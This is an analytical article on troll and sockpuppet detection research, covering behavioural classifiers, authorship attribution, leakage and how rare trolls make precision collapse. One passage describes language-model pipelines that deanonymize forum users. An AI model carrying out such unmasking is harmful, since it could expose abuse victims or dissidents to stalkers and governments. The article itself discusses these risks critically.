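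Ezzeddine, Ayoub and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing Influence Campaigns in the Age of LLMs*, applied an LSTM to the same accounts. An LSTM is a neural network that processes a sequence one step at a time and retains information from earlier steps. They cut each account's history into shorter sequences and used the network to classify each one. An account's "Troll Score" is the share of its sequences classified as a troll's, and accounts above a threshold count as trolls. The AUC was about 99% for single sequences and 90.5% for accounts. When the researchers removed the feedback and kept only the actions, the AUC for sequences fell to about 82%.

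The published counts suggest that this drop reflects how often trolls did nothing, rather than how they acted in response to feedback. Removing the feedback also removed every step in which an account received a reaction and did nothing. The number of 50-step troll sequences fell from 64,984 to 7,709, while the number for ordinary users fell only from 102,101 to 93,721. These inactive steps must therefore have made up nearly nine-tenths of the trolls' steps and less than a tenth of the ordinary users', and a classifier could do very well using that difference alone.

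Some of this difference may come from how the tweets were collected. The trolls' tweets came from a paid archive, while ordinary users' tweets came from keyword searches, which may have missed many of the reactions those users received. The paper does not mention keeping each account's sequences together when dividing the data, so the network may have trained on some parts of an account's history and been tested on others. Ezzeddine and colleagues called the accuracy "surprisingly high" and did not expect to match it in harder conditions.

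On 145 accounts from several countries' campaigns during the 2020 US election, the newer behavioural method had an AUC of 80.1%, slightly below the 81.8% of the older reward method. Two methods based mainly on language did much better, with AUCs of at least 96.9% on these accounts and 99.7% on the Russian ones. The argument for studying behaviour is that operators can now use chatbots to disguise their language, while changing their routine might make their work less effective.

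### Ninety-nine accounts on Reddit

Schneider and colleagues tested the idea on Reddit's list of 944 suspected Russian accounts, the source of TrollMagnifier's seed list. They found activity for only 147 of these accounts, and 99 remained after they dropped those with fewer than ten posts, comments and received replies in total.

In each of 25 runs, they paired every troll with an ordinary user and cut the ordinary user's history to a similar length, so that the classifier could not simply pick out the more active accounts. Three-fold cross-validation then tested each account once per run. The table gives the median macro-F1.

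| Features | First three actions | First 50 actions | Whole history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical policy | 91.4% | 94.4% | 93.9% |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | 88.9% | 92.9% | 93.4% |
| GAIL | 88.9% | 94.4% | 94.9% |
| Text | 74.2% | 89.7% | 91.2% |

When given an account's whole history, the classifier based on the order of actions has a modest lead over the one based on text. Each test fold had about 66 accounts, so the gap between 94.9% and 91.2% amounts to two or three accounts per fold. The size of the lead also depends on the text model. *Cross-Platform Production Signatures of State-Linked Information Operations* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) later reported that a different text model reached an AUC of 0.980 on Reddit, compared with 0.993 for a reconstruction of the empirical-policy classifier.

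The lead after three actions is much larger and would matter more in practice, because a platform could act before an account had built an audience. Three steps can fill at most three of the 72 numbers, so the classifier has little information beyond whether an account began by opening threads or by joining other people's. Schneider and colleagues found that trolls often opened several threads in quick succession, while ordinary users usually started with replies.

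They suggest that newcomers hesitate to open threads because they are still learning a forum's customs. But some of the ordinary users had probably joined Reddit years before the data begin in January 2015. Their first recorded actions would then come from the middle of their time on the site, when they already had favourite discussions to return to. The listed accounts, by contrast, were created mainly between May 2015 and October 2016, according to Global Voices' *In the Fight Against Pro-Kremlin Bots, Tech Companies Are Suspending Regular Users* (2018).

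### Broadcasting without conversation

Over whole histories, too, trolls started threads and rarely replied. Schneider and colleagues sorted the 99 trolls into three groups by their GAIL policies. In the largest group, with 50 accounts, opening threads made up a median of 84.6% of the action probabilities. The next group, with 31 accounts, mostly commented directly on opening posts (72.5%). Both groups almost never replied to another comment. The other 18 accounts behaved more like ordinary users, but opened threads far more often than ordinary users did (34.4% compared with 4.9%).

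If the difference is this simple, a classifier may not need states or policies. BLOC, a comparison method in the study's supplement, provides a good test. It represents an account's history as a string of symbols for opening a thread, commenting, replying, and the length of the pauses between these actions. Its simplest version counts the symbols and ignores their order. After ten actions, this version scored 89.8%, compared with 90.2% for GAIL and 89.5% for the empirical policy. Counting pairs or triples of neighbouring symbols, which would capture some of the order, did not improve the result.

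At that length, the order of actions added nothing measurable to a count of actions and pauses. Order may matter more in longer histories, but in the supplement BLOC also came close to the policies at about 20 actions. The policies had their clearest advantage in histories of fewer than ten actions.

A detector that identifies trolls by their broadcasting will also miss those who provoke people in conversation. When Yuan and colleagues grouped 662 Reddit users by their policies, 124 were "Disagreers", who frequently posted disagreeing replies and did not wait for an answer. Some of these users may be trolls in the everyday sense, but a classifier trained on the Russian accounts would probably label them ordinary because they reply so much.

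Operators could exploit this. To test resistance to evasion, Schneider and colleagues replaced some actions with random ones. With 10% replaced, the empirical policy's score fell by only one point. But an operator trying to avoid detection would not act at random, and could reply to people more often. The researchers also simulated stolen accounts that behaved normally before a troll took over. When the normal period made up 10% of the history, the empirical policy scored 90.1% and text 88.1%. At 50%, the two scores were about equal, at 86.1% and 86.6%.

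### Fifteen chosen forums

The choice of ordinary users probably made the task easier. Schneider and colleagues drew them from people active in 15 forums on subjects such as news, politics and human rights. For each forum and year, they took the 50 most active users and a sample from each quarter of the activity ranking. The accounts averaged more than 3,000 steps each, so many of the ordinary users were heavy commenters. Their histories were shortened to match the trolls', but they still showed the behaviour of heavy commenters.

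The trolls spent much of their time in forums that Yuan and colleagues do not describe. These included r/uncen, their most frequent forum, with 11.3% of their activity, and three others in their top five: r/Bad_Cop_No_Donut, which is about police misconduct, r/CryptoCurrency and r/funny.

Yuan and colleagues found many Disagreers in r/news and r/politics but none in r/memes or r/Minecraft, where threads often start with a picture and people comment on it without much discussion. Some of the difference between a troll who shares pictures in r/funny and a regular in r/politics will therefore come from the forum. Honest users can also resemble the trolls. Of the 662 honest users, 25 mostly opened threads and another 114 mostly commented on opening posts.

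Tian and Rizoiu had the same problem with a similar set of ordinary users, and describe the trolls as "mostly submitters in a comment-heavy reference". Scores based on the mix of actions in three Twitter campaigns ranked the Reddit trolls above ordinary users with an AUC of 0.94. A score based on a Chinese campaign almost perfectly reversed the ranking, with an AUC of 0.06. All four scores in effect sorted the accounts by the share of their posts that started threads. The AUC for posting pace also depended on the choice of controls. It was 0.26 against the original heavy commenters but 0.50, or chance, against ordinary users with 30 to 1,000 actions.

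A fairer test would pair each troll with an ordinary user from the same forums who opened threads equally often. The score would probably fall, though it is unclear by how much.

### Trolling or a day's work?

All 99 accounts supposedly belonged to one employer, so the classifier may have learned the habits of that particular office. Tian and Rizoiu provide some evidence against this. They trained separate policies on Twitter accounts from Russian, Iranian, Venezuelan and Chinese campaigns, this time combining each action with the length of the pause before it. Each policy ranked the accounts of every other campaign above ordinary users, with AUCs between 0.96 and 1, but the policies were poor at ranking their own campaign above the others (0.24 to 0.80). State campaigns therefore seem to use Twitter in a similar way, which differs from how most people use it.

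Other organisations may work in the same way. Schneider and colleagues found that the Reddit trolls were busiest between 12:00 and 14:00 UTC, and interpreted this as an attempt to shape morning discussions in the United States. But those hours were also 15:00 to 17:00 in St Petersburg. Tian and Rizoiu found that the accounts posted during Moscow office hours on both Reddit and Twitter, and that the hour of posting alone separated them from ordinary Reddit users with an AUC of up to 0.92.

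Ordinary users whom their detector wrongly flagged also tended to post on weekdays. On Telegram, a messaging service with public channels, a version based on daily and weekly schedules was apparently better at recognising professional publishers than propaganda. It flagged 67% of 91 verified channels, but only 43.5% of 23 channels that shared sources with Iranian news outlets.

The policies in *Beyond Content* contain no clock times, so office hours cannot explain their scores. But newspapers' and marketers' accounts would also open many threads and answer few people, and none of the three troll studies from 2020 to 2026 used such accounts as a separate control group. Until a study does, the results support only the narrower claim that the method can find accounts that broadcast like the known campaigns. A person then has to find out why an account behaves that way.

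### Three accounts that looked ordinary

The classifiers consistently classified three of the 99 listed accounts, which Schneider and colleagues call A, B and C, as ordinary users. Opening threads made up 5.1%, 28.8% and 4.1% of their action probabilities, and all three concentrated on replies, which reached 77.5% for C. The researchers read the accounts' posts and found no clear signs of state influence. They suggest that Reddit listed the accounts by mistake or had identified them from private data such as IP addresses, or that operators used them as personal or cover accounts.

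Reddit's list contained some mistakes. Global Voices investigated ajcrwl, a user from the Russian city of Omsk who had posted about growing roses and the video game *Dishonored 2*. This user had three accounts on the list, sometimes used a VPN, and had recently closed one account and immediately opened another. Within a week of publishing the list, Reddit removed all three accounts from it and restored them. It also cleared an American living in Georgia, who had warned Twitter in 2014 about a hoax that journalists later traced to the Internet Research Agency.

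Four errors out of 944 is a tiny share, but the rate among active accounts could be higher. DFRLab's *#TrollTracker* (2018) found that 662 of the listed accounts were largely inactive and had zero karma, Reddit's count of upvotes minus downvotes. Anyone whose account was wrongly listed among these had little reason to complain. If all four errors were among the 99 accounts in the study, they would make up 4% of its trolls.

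The listing could have been based on private data and still have been a mistake, because such data can mislead. Global Voices suspects that ajcrwl's VPN and multiple accounts triggered the listing. The same data could equally have exposed a real operator whose posts revealed nothing.

Operators did post harmless material. DFRLab describes one listed account, DorothieBell, that mostly shared cats, jokes and recipes but also attacked Hillary Clinton, so anyone who read far enough could see its political purpose. This supports the idea that operators hid propaganda among harmless posts better than the idea that they kept separate cover accounts free of it. An employee might also have used a private account at the office, in which case Reddit would have identified the building correctly but wrongly listed the account as a troll account.

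A mistake by Reddit seems at least as likely as a cover account, since Reddit has admitted mistakes of this kind and the posts contain no propaganda. Schneider and colleagues know the three usernames, so they could partly test this explanation by checking whether any belong to the four accounts that Reddit cleared. If all three belonged to innocent people, the classifier would have been right about them, and its accuracy would be about 1.5 percentage points higher than reported.

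## Linking an anonymous troll account to the person behind it

Somebody ran each of accounts A, B and C, so whether Reddit listed them by mistake has a definite answer, though outsiders may never learn it. Authorship attribution, the task of working out who wrote a text, therefore has more reliable labels than troll detection. A researcher who collects tweets from 20 people's own accounts can be almost sure who wrote each tweet, unless someone shared a password, and does not have to judge anybody's intent.

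### A bully at an elementary school

In *Supervised machine learning for the detection of troll profiles in twitter* (2016), Galán-García, Gaviria de la Puerta and colleagues used authorship attribution in a real case of cyberbullying, which they first presented in 2013. Somebody was using a Twitter account to troll several pupils at an elementary school. The researchers assumed that the bully also had an ordinary Twitter account with some link to the troll account, so they looked for the bully among the troll account's followers.

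Salawu, He and Lumsden report in their survey, *Approaches to Automated Detection of Cyberbullying*, that the researchers collected 17,536 tweets from 92 users, or about 190 each. The features were each tweet's text, language, time of posting, location and Twitter client, meaning the app or website used to post it.

In authorship attribution, each training text is labelled with its author's name. The classifier learns what distinguishes one person's tweets from another's, then picks the person whose tweets the anonymous ones most resemble. Use of an unusual app or a habit of tweeting at 6 a.m. can help as much as a recurring spelling mistake. Location is less useful within a school, since most pupils live in the same area.

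Galán-García and colleagues compared four classifiers: two versions of the support vector machine, a decision tree and a random forest. All four consistently ranked the same three users as likely to have written the offending tweets. The school's authorities later helped identify one of the three, a student, as the bully.

This was probably not luck. If the culprit was one of 91 followers, three names picked at random would include the right one only 3.3% of the time. But the classifiers may have merely used location to rule out followers who didn't attend the school. If that left 15 followers, three random names would include the culprit 20% of the time.

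It is also a single case, and a similar case in which the classifiers identified the wrong child would probably not have been published. The outcome is weaker confirmation if staff questioned only the three people named, because they would then have been unlikely to find a culprit outside that group.

### Finding trolls and naming them

The study's title refers to "the detection of troll profiles", a phrase that covers both detecting that an account belongs to a troll and identifying the person who runs it. The pupils already knew that the account was trolling them, so the classifiers only had to help identify who ran it. The classifiers' labels were people's names, and the same method could have identified the author of an anonymous account that did no trolling.

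Troll detection relies on features that trolls share, whereas authorship classification relies on features that distinguish one person from everyone else, including other trolls. A habit of insulting people helps identify trolls but does little to show which of two rude pupils wrote a tweet.

*A Survey on Troll Detection* treats identity falsification as a related problem that researchers studied before trolling, and notes that users who falsify their identity are only occasionally trolls. A classifier might therefore be excellent at identifying authors but unable to recognise trolls, so a percentage from an authorship study cannot be compared with, for example, the 95.5% that TrollPacifier achieved.

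### When the culprit is not on the list

A classifier trained on a fixed list of suspects must attribute every tweet to one of them, even if none of them wrote it. Researchers call such a list a closed set. In an invented example, a school trains a classifier to tell 19 pupils apart by their tweets. The troll account belongs to a twentieth pupil, who is not on the list because he has no ordinary Twitter account. The classifier still attributes each of the troll account's 200 tweets to one of the 19 pupils.

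| Suspect | Tweets assigned | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nora | 46 | 23% |
| Max | 30 | 15% |
| The other 17 pupils | 124 | 62% |

Nora's 23% only shows that she writes more like Leo than the other 18 pupils do, perhaps because she and Leo are friends and use the same slang. It looks incriminating because each pupil would get about 5% if the tweets were spread evenly. Collecting more tweets would make things worse, because Nora would get about 460 out of 2,000 and her lead over Max would look even more convincing.

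Trying several classifiers gives little protection against a false accusation. If they all use the same features and the same 19 suspects, they may all pick Nora for the same reason, so agreement among the four classifiers in the school study is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent witnesses. Cross-validation does not reveal the problem either, because all the test tweets come from the 19 pupils. A classifier could be 100% accurate in that test and still identify an innocent pupil as the troll if the real troll is not one of the 19.

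Some classifiers give a probability for each suspect, but those probabilities add up to 100% across the list. They have to be multiplied by the chance that the culprit is on the list at all:

P(Nora did it) = P(Nora did it, if one of the 19 did) × P(one of the 19 did)

If the classifier gives Nora 80%, and the school thinks there is a 60% chance that the bully is among the 19, the probability that she is the bully is 0.80 × 0.60, or 48%. The 60% has to come from evidence other than the classifier, such as an insult that mentions something only her class could know.

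Salawu and colleagues point out, and Galán-García and colleagues acknowledge, that a troll account will not always have a link to its owner's real account. A bully can avoid the method by not following the troll account from an ordinary one.

### Letting the classifier answer "none of these"

An open-set method can return no name. The simplest version returns a suspect only if the score is above a threshold. To choose the threshold, the researcher needs to know how high an innocent person can score when the real author is not among the candidates. The school could measure this by removing one pupil at a time from the training data, giving the classifier that pupil's tweets, and recording the highest share that any of the other 18 receives.

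If the highest share exceeded 23% in eight of these 19 trials, Nora's result would be unremarkable. If no innocent pupil ever got more than 45%, the school might use that as its threshold, and it would accuse nobody in this case. However, 19 trials are too few to be sure, because even if none of them produced a false accusation, the true rate of false accusations could plausibly be as high as 15%.

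The trials should also resemble the real task. People may write differently on a troll account than under their own name, so a threshold based only on ordinary tweets could be wrong. Better test data would include pairs of accounts that one person uses for different purposes, and tweets by many other children of the same age.

Another approach, authorship verification, tests each suspect separately to determine whether the same person wrote both sets of tweets, so the result can be "no" for all 19. But the classifier still needs examples of other people's writing, and *Detecting Sockpuppets in Deceptive Opinion Spam* (2017) explains that a representative sample is very hard to obtain because the number of possible authors is unlimited.

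### Several accounts, one person

Sockpuppet detection aims to determine whether one person runs several accounts, which does not require knowing anyone's real name. According to *Sockpuppet Detection in Wikipedia* (2013), Wikipedia's policies expect each person to have one account, but the software does not enforce this. *An Army of Me* (2017) lists several motives for opening extra accounts, including creating a false impression of consensus and vandalising articles.

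Investigations on Wikipedia are manual. *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning* (2025) describes how users argue their case before an administrator, who may also consult technical logs. Only administrators with special privileges, called checkusers, can see IP addresses. Researchers use the results of these investigations as labels, and *An Army of Me* attributes the large number of Wikipedia studies to the availability of this manually checked data.

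These labels are better evidence than an accusation by another user, but they are still administrators' judgments and can be wrong. Two students in the same dormitory, for example, may share an IP address and be mistaken for one person. If similarities in wording persuaded an administrator, a classifier that compares wording will partly repeat the administrator's reasoning. Sockpuppets that nobody suspected will appear in the data as separate people.

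*Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning* reports that linear classifiers using features of writing style have given consistent results on this task, but struggle with short texts, which are usually all that a sockpuppet leaves behind. They also tend to be built on the assumption that authors are not trying to disguise their style, and those who are can easily evade the common features. The paper uses meta-learning, which trains a model on many small tasks so that it can adapt to a new one from a few examples.

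Fake reviews are an extreme case because their authors often use an account only once. *Detecting Sockpuppets in Deceptive Opinion Spam* suggests that a website could first use IP addresses and session logs to narrow the search to a few accounts, then compare the writing. Having fewer accounts to compare makes the task much easier, but only the website's administrators have the logs.

*An Army of Me* cites research in which people who wrote deceptively to hide their identity used more personal pronouns and shorter sentences. These traits might help show that someone is hiding their identity, but not who they are.

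In comment sections, a person can use a second account to praise the first one's arguments, whereas sockpuppets on Wikipedia mainly edit articles and have little need to talk to each other. A detector could therefore also look for accounts that repeatedly join the same discussions and take the same side. But two friends or members of the same party would do this too, so the detector would also need evidence from writing style or login records.

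### Language models as investigators

Older methods of identifying people needed either a skilled investigator or structured data, such as lists of film ratings. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) shows that language models can now do much of the work of identifying people from ordinary posts. The models rely largely on what people reveal about themselves, such as a profession, a city or an unusual hobby, but also on how they write.

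To obtain reliable labels, the researchers chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave a description of each user to a language model that could search the web. The model identified 226 people (67%), named the wrong person in 25 cases, and gave no answer for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

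They also tried to identify people from interviews that Anthropic had published after partly removing identifying details. Among 33 scientists who discussed their past research, the model named 11, and the researchers judged nine of the names to be correct. These results are less certain because the researchers had no confirmed identities and had to check the matches by hand.

In larger tests, the researchers replaced the web search with a fixed collection of profiles. A language model summarised each person's posts, a search found similar profiles, and a model compared the best candidates and rated its confidence. At a threshold where 99% of the named matches were correct, the system found 45.1% of Hacker News users' LinkedIn profiles, compared with 0.1% for an adaptation of an older method. Without the detailed comparison, the search found only 4.4%. At the same precision, the system correctly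 matched only 2.8% of people across Reddit's film forums.

The Hacker News figures probably overstate the danger to people who try to stay anonymous. Lermen and colleagues point out that users who link to their LinkedIn profiles may not have cared much about anonymity. A troll account that contains little except insults would also give a model less identifying information than years of posts about someone's job. But language models have improved since February 2026, so newer ones may do better on the same task.

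The system can decline to answer, but most of the larger tests were run on the assumption that every person had a match in the collection. When few people have a match, most of the names the system gives can be wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system correctly names 45% of the people who are in a collection and wrongly names somebody for 1% of those who are not. If someone runs it on 10,000 accounts and only 100 of their owners are in the collection, it will name 45 people correctly and 99 wrongly, so more than two-thirds of the names will be wrong.

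Lermen and colleagues argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to real profiles, because a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to guess wrong more often on them. This is reasonable if the attacker has calibrated the system on people who have no match, but tests in which everyone has a match do not support it.

### People with good reason to hide

A method for identifying the person behind a troll account can also expose victims of abuse who post anonymously. Lermen and colleagues mention doxxing, which is publishing someone's identity against their will, and a stalker who knows the victim's name and wants to find their anonymous account. A woman who has left a violent partner might write about it under a pseudonym, and the details that make her posts useful to others in her position could lead him to her. A government could use the same approach to identify its anonymous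 critics.

The main change is that identifying someone costs less, even if the models are no better than a good detective. Few people would pay an investigator to spend hours on a stranger who annoyed them, but many could afford a few dollars for a model to do it. Lermen and colleagues did not publish their prompts or the agent, and they tested no truly pseudonymous accounts on Hacker News or Reddit. These precautions limit the harm from their study, but other people can build similar systems.

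*Sockpuppet Detection in Wikipedia* describes Wikipedia checkusers' access to IP addresses as a violation of privacy. Automated comparison of writing could reduce the need for that access, but it could also threaten privacy, because anybody can copy public posts into a language model, while only a few trusted people can look up IP addresses.

Wrong answers cause harm too. If a school publicly names Nora, she may be punished or bullied for something Leo did, and she can hardly prove she did not write an anonymous tweet. A classifier's answer is therefore better used as a private lead and checked against evidence other than writing style, such as the platform's login records. Often nobody needs a name, because a platform can suspend an abusive account without knowing who owns it.

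## What a reported accuracy measures when trolls are rare

A platform that uses a classifier to help decide which accounts to suspend needs to know how many of the suspended users will be innocent. It can't work this out from a published accuracy, because researchers usually test on samples in which trolls are far more common than on the platform. The measured accuracy also depends on which ordinary users the researchers choose for comparison.

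### Choosing the control accounts

Random users, like the controls in the TrollPacifier study, make the easiest control group. Trolls found in political quarrels will probably post more, write more about politics and receive more replies than random users do. A classifier can therefore score well by recognising busy political commenters, and a platform that uses such a classifier will flag the civil ones too.

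Researchers can remove one of these differences by matching users on activity. Cheng and colleagues did this to get their average AUC of 0.82. When they compared the banned commenters with all other users instead, the AUC rose to 0.87, so the classifier put 13% of pairs in the wrong order instead of 18%. The difference is fairly small, perhaps because the classifier used only each user's first ten posts and couldn't predict from them who would go on to write hundreds.

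A site that wants to rank all its users should expect something closer to 0.87, while 0.82 is a better guide to how well the classifier does without help from differences in activity. But if some people post a lot because they are trolling, matching users on activity removes real evidence.

Same-topic controls come from the threads or forums where the trolls posted, as in TrollMagnifier. The classifier can then no longer identify trolls by topic, but it can still learn to identify them by the side they take. If most known trolls in a set of immigration threads oppose immigration, sincere opponents will get high scores unless the controls include plenty of them.

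### Undetected trolls among the controls

Some controls will be trolls whom nobody has caught. They can make a classifier look worse or better than it is, depending on whether they behave like the known trolls.

Suppose a test uses 100 known trolls and 2,000 controls, but 100 of the controls are hidden trolls. The classifier flags 95% of known trolls and 5% of normal users. If the hidden trolls behave like the known ones, it will flag 95 of them along with 95 of the 1,900 normal users. The researcher will count all 190 as false alarms and report a false-positive rate of 9.5%, nearly double the true rate. The measured AUC will also be too low, because a known troll will score higher than a hidden one only about half the time. A true AUC of 0.90 would be measured as 0.88.

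If the hidden trolls instead look like normal users, the classifier will flag only about five of them. The false-positive rate will seem to be 5%, and the reported recall will still be 95%, since it covers only the known trolls. But the classifier will catch only 100 of the 200 trolls in the data, so its true recall will be 50%. This error is more worrying because the trolls who escape detection are probably the ones who behave most like everyone else.

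One remedy is positive-unlabelled learning, which treats the control accounts as unlabelled instead of normal. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) notes that this makes prevalence, the share of all accounts that are trolls, an explicit part of the problem.

### From recall to precision

Precision depends on recall, on prevalence and on the false-positive rate, which is the share of normal accounts that the classifier flags. Among N accounts with prevalence π, there are πN trolls, and a classifier with recall R flags RπN of them. There are also (1 − π)N normal accounts, and with a false-positive rate F it flags F(1 − π)N of those. Dividing the flagged trolls by all flagged accounts, N cancels out:

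precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

The table applies this to a million accounts and a detector with 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate.

| Prevalence | Trolls flagged | Others flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475,000 | 25,000 | 95% |
| 3.3% (CNN's ban rate) | 31,350 | 48,350 | 39% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 49,950 | 1.9% |

The detector is 95% accurate in every row, and its AUC would not change either. The same arithmetic applies to other detectors of rare things. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) gives the example of a detector of AI-generated images with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. If 1% of images are synthetic, only about 48% of the images it flags will be synthetic.

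To make a flagged account as likely to be a troll as not, the two terms in the denominator have to be equal:

F = πR / (1 − π) = 0.001 × 0.95 / 0.999 = 0.095%

At a prevalence of 0.1%, the detector could therefore raise no more than one false alarm for about every 1,050 normal accounts, but it now raises one for every 20. For nine in ten flagged accounts to be trolls, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.011%.

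Most studies in this field are too small to show that a detector's false-positive rate is below 0.095%. A classifier that makes no errors on n controls could still plausibly have a false-positive rate as high as 3/n, so a researcher would need about 3,200 controls without a single false alarm. With TrollPacifier's 500 normal accounts, even a perfect result would leave rates up to 0.6% plausible.

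Published scores can also be used to estimate precision at a realistic prevalence. Cheng and colleagues report an average accuracy of 74% and an F1 of 0.71 on data in which half the users were banned. These scores imply a recall of about 64% and a false-positive rate of about 16%. At CNN's ban rate, the precision would be roughly 12%, so about seven of every eight flagged users would be people moderators never banned. The estimate is rough because the scores are averages over three sites and the controls were unusually active users.

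The Reddit classifier has a similar problem. It scored 94.9% on 99 trolls and 99 controls, which Schneider and colleagues drew from a set of 12,064 accounts. If it made errors equally often in both groups, it would flag about 94 trolls and 610 ordinary users in the full set. Schneider and colleagues recommend sending uncertain cases to analysts instead of acting on them automatically.

### Bans, queues and estimates

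Whether a platform should let a classifier ban people on its own depends on how it weighs wrongful bans against missed trolls. If it considers one wrongful ban as bad as leaving nine trolls active, it should ban only accounts with at least a 90% chance of belonging to trolls. A precision of 39% is far too low for that, and 1.9% would mean banning about 53 innocent people for every troll. These people could lose their contacts, their old posts and sometimes part of their income, and a public accusation of working for a foreign government could damage their reputation beyond the platform.

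The platform could ban only the highest-scoring accounts, but it would need to measure precision separately for that group, because an average over all flagged accounts would not show it.

Low precision may still be good enough for choosing which accounts a person should read. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a moderator would find one troll per thousand accounts by reading at random, and one in 54 by reading flagged accounts. But at five minutes each, the 50,900 flagged accounts would take one person more than two years to read. Review would be a much better use of time at CNN's ban rate, where one in every two or three flagged accounts would be a troll.

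Reviewers make mistakes too. If they recognise 80% of trolls and mistake 2% of normal users for trolls, they will confirm 760 of the 950 flagged trolls but also 999 normal users. Human review would raise precision from 1.9% to 43%, which is still too low to ban accounts without further evidence or a second reviewer.

Researchers may only want to know how common trolls are. Counting flagged accounts would give 5.09% instead of 0.1%, but anyone who knows the error rates can correct the estimate:

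prevalence = (share flagged − F) / (R − F) = (0.0509 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.1%

When trolls are rare, this correction works only with an extremely accurate value of F, the false-positive rate. If the true rate were 5.1% and the researcher assumed 5.0%, the corrected estimate would be 0.21%, twice the real figure. At CNN's ban rate, the same mistake would change the estimate only from 3.3% to 3.4%.

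### Recognising the author instead of the abuse

All these calculations assume that the researcher has measured recall and false positives correctly. Leakage can make both look much better than they are.

Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, examined a popular collection of tweets labelled "racist", "sexist" or neither. They could still retrieve 14,949 of the tweets, by 1,590 users. Two of those users had written 65% of the hateful tweets, and eight had written all the racist ones. A classifier could therefore do well by learning how a few people write. Arango and colleagues calculated that a rule that only recognised the two most prolific authors would have a macro-F1 of 87%.

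They then repeated the experiments behind two leading methods, one by Badjatiya and colleagues and the other by Agrawal and Awekar. Both had procedural errors. Badjatiya and colleagues derived their word features from all the labelled tweets, including those later used for testing. Agrawal and Awekar duplicated the hateful tweets before dividing the data, so the same tweet could end up in both the training and test sets. The table gives the macro-F1 before and after Arango and colleagues corrected these errors, and again when they also kept each author's tweets in the same set.

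| Test | Badjatiya and colleagues | Agrawal and Awekar |
|---|---|---|
| Original procedure | 93.1% | 94.5% |
| Errors corrected | 73.1% | 79.6% |
| No author in both training and test sets | 43.9% | 34.9% |

In the last test, the two methods found only 15.4% and 3.5% of the hateful tweets. That test is not quite comparable with the others, because it combined racist and sexist tweets into one class. The results dropped both because the classifiers could no longer recognise authors and because the hateful tweets in their training data came from very few people, which gave them little chance to learn what different people's abuse has in common.

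Arango and colleagues tried to fix the second problem by limiting each user to 250 tweets per class and adding hateful tweets from another collection. The two methods then reached 78.4% and 75.8% when no author appeared in both the training and test data. This suggests that a wider range of authors helps, but a classifier could also gain by recognising which collection a tweet came from, because the second collection supplied about half of the hateful tweets and none of the harmless ones.

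A study that gives each account one row avoids the simplest version of this problem. But one employee may run ten troll accounts, and a random split will probably put some of them in the training data and others in the test data. Researchers can prevent this by keeping all of an operator's accounts on the same side of the split, or all of a campaign's accounts if they don't know the operators.

Topics can leak in the same way if most of the trolls come from a keyword search and most of the controls do not, as may have happened in the Gamergate study. Finding both groups with the same keywords reduces this risk, as does testing on topics absent from the training data.

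### The earthquake rule

Research on bots provides the clearest examples of classifiers that rely on quirks of data collection. Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, tested small decision trees on the standard datasets of Twitter bots and humans. Each tree used at most four yes-or-no questions about an account. On nine of the ten datasets with a published score, the tree's accuracy was within ten percentage points of the best result.

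In one collection of 3,474 humans and 10,894 bots, checking whether an account had ever tweeted the word "earthquake" was enough to tell them apart with 98% accuracy. The humans came from an earlier project on natural disasters, in which an automated account had replied to people who mentioned earthquakes and asked them for more information. A deep neural network was only two percentage points more accurate. In another collection, checking whether Twitter had verified the account gave 82% accuracy, five points below the best model. Its creators had started from well-known users and automatically labelled every verified account human.

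If bots really are easy to recognise, a classifier trained on several collections should also work on a new one. Hays and colleagues left out each collection in turn and trained a classifier on the others. The average of its accuracy on bots and its accuracy on humans, which would be 50% by chance, was between 52% and 62% on seven of the ten omitted collections. The other three, where it did better, shared accounts or collection methods with the training data.

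Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*, object that comparing a rule fitted to one collection with detectors designed for many kinds of bots is unfair. They also argue that nobody can build an unbiased collection, because bots belong to networks with a common owner and purpose and so resemble each other, and because nobody can draw a random sample of accounts that are trying to stay hidden. They say that researchers had acknowledged these weaknesses long before 2023.

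The argument about hidden accounts is convincing and applies equally to trolls. But it doesn't explain the earthquake rule, which worked because of how the *humans* were chosen. The creators of a collection can avoid that kind of bias, or at least describe it. Cresci, who led the reply, also led the work that produced the earthquake collection. His group warns against features that reveal how the researchers collected the accounts, which supports part of the criticism.

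### Politicians mistaken for bots

In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) tested Botometer, then the most popular bot detector in the social sciences, on accounts that should have been easy to classify. The human accounts included those of members of the US Congress and the German parliament, and many of the bots openly described themselves as bots. They collected Botometer scores for 4,134 accounts daily for three months in 2019.

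The AUC was 0.85 on all the accounts together. Resampling the data so that 15% of accounts were bots, an estimate of the share on Twitter, left the AUC at 0.85. But the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision at every level of recall, fell from 0.77 to 0.50. At a threshold from an earlier study, precision was 59% and recall was 20%.

The results were worse for German politicians. Only 24% of the accounts classified as bots were bots, and the detector found only 10% of the bots. Those figures imply a false-positive rate of between 5% and 6%, which might seem acceptable if a paper reported only that rate. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser looked at 27 wrongly flagged politicians and found automation in only one account, whose owner had linked it to her Facebook page. Most of the others had hardly tweeted.

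Scores also changed from day to day. During the three months, 27.2% of the accounts in the main bot group and 7.4% of the German politicians crossed the threshold at least once. A platform that checked every day and acted on any high score would therefore accuse more innocent people than one would expect from a single test.

These figures apply to a version of Botometer that its makers have since replaced, and politicians are not typical users. The 15% prevalence is also an assumption, and a high one for trolls. At a prevalence of 1%, precision for the German group would be below 2%.

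### Testing at realistic prevalence

Very few studies test a detector on data where abuse is as rare as in ordinary use, because someone has to label a huge number of harmless examples. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) did this for posts in *HateDay*. Their annotators labelled 240,000 tweets from a single day in 2022, sampled at random within eight languages and four English-speaking countries. On average, 0.7% were hateful.

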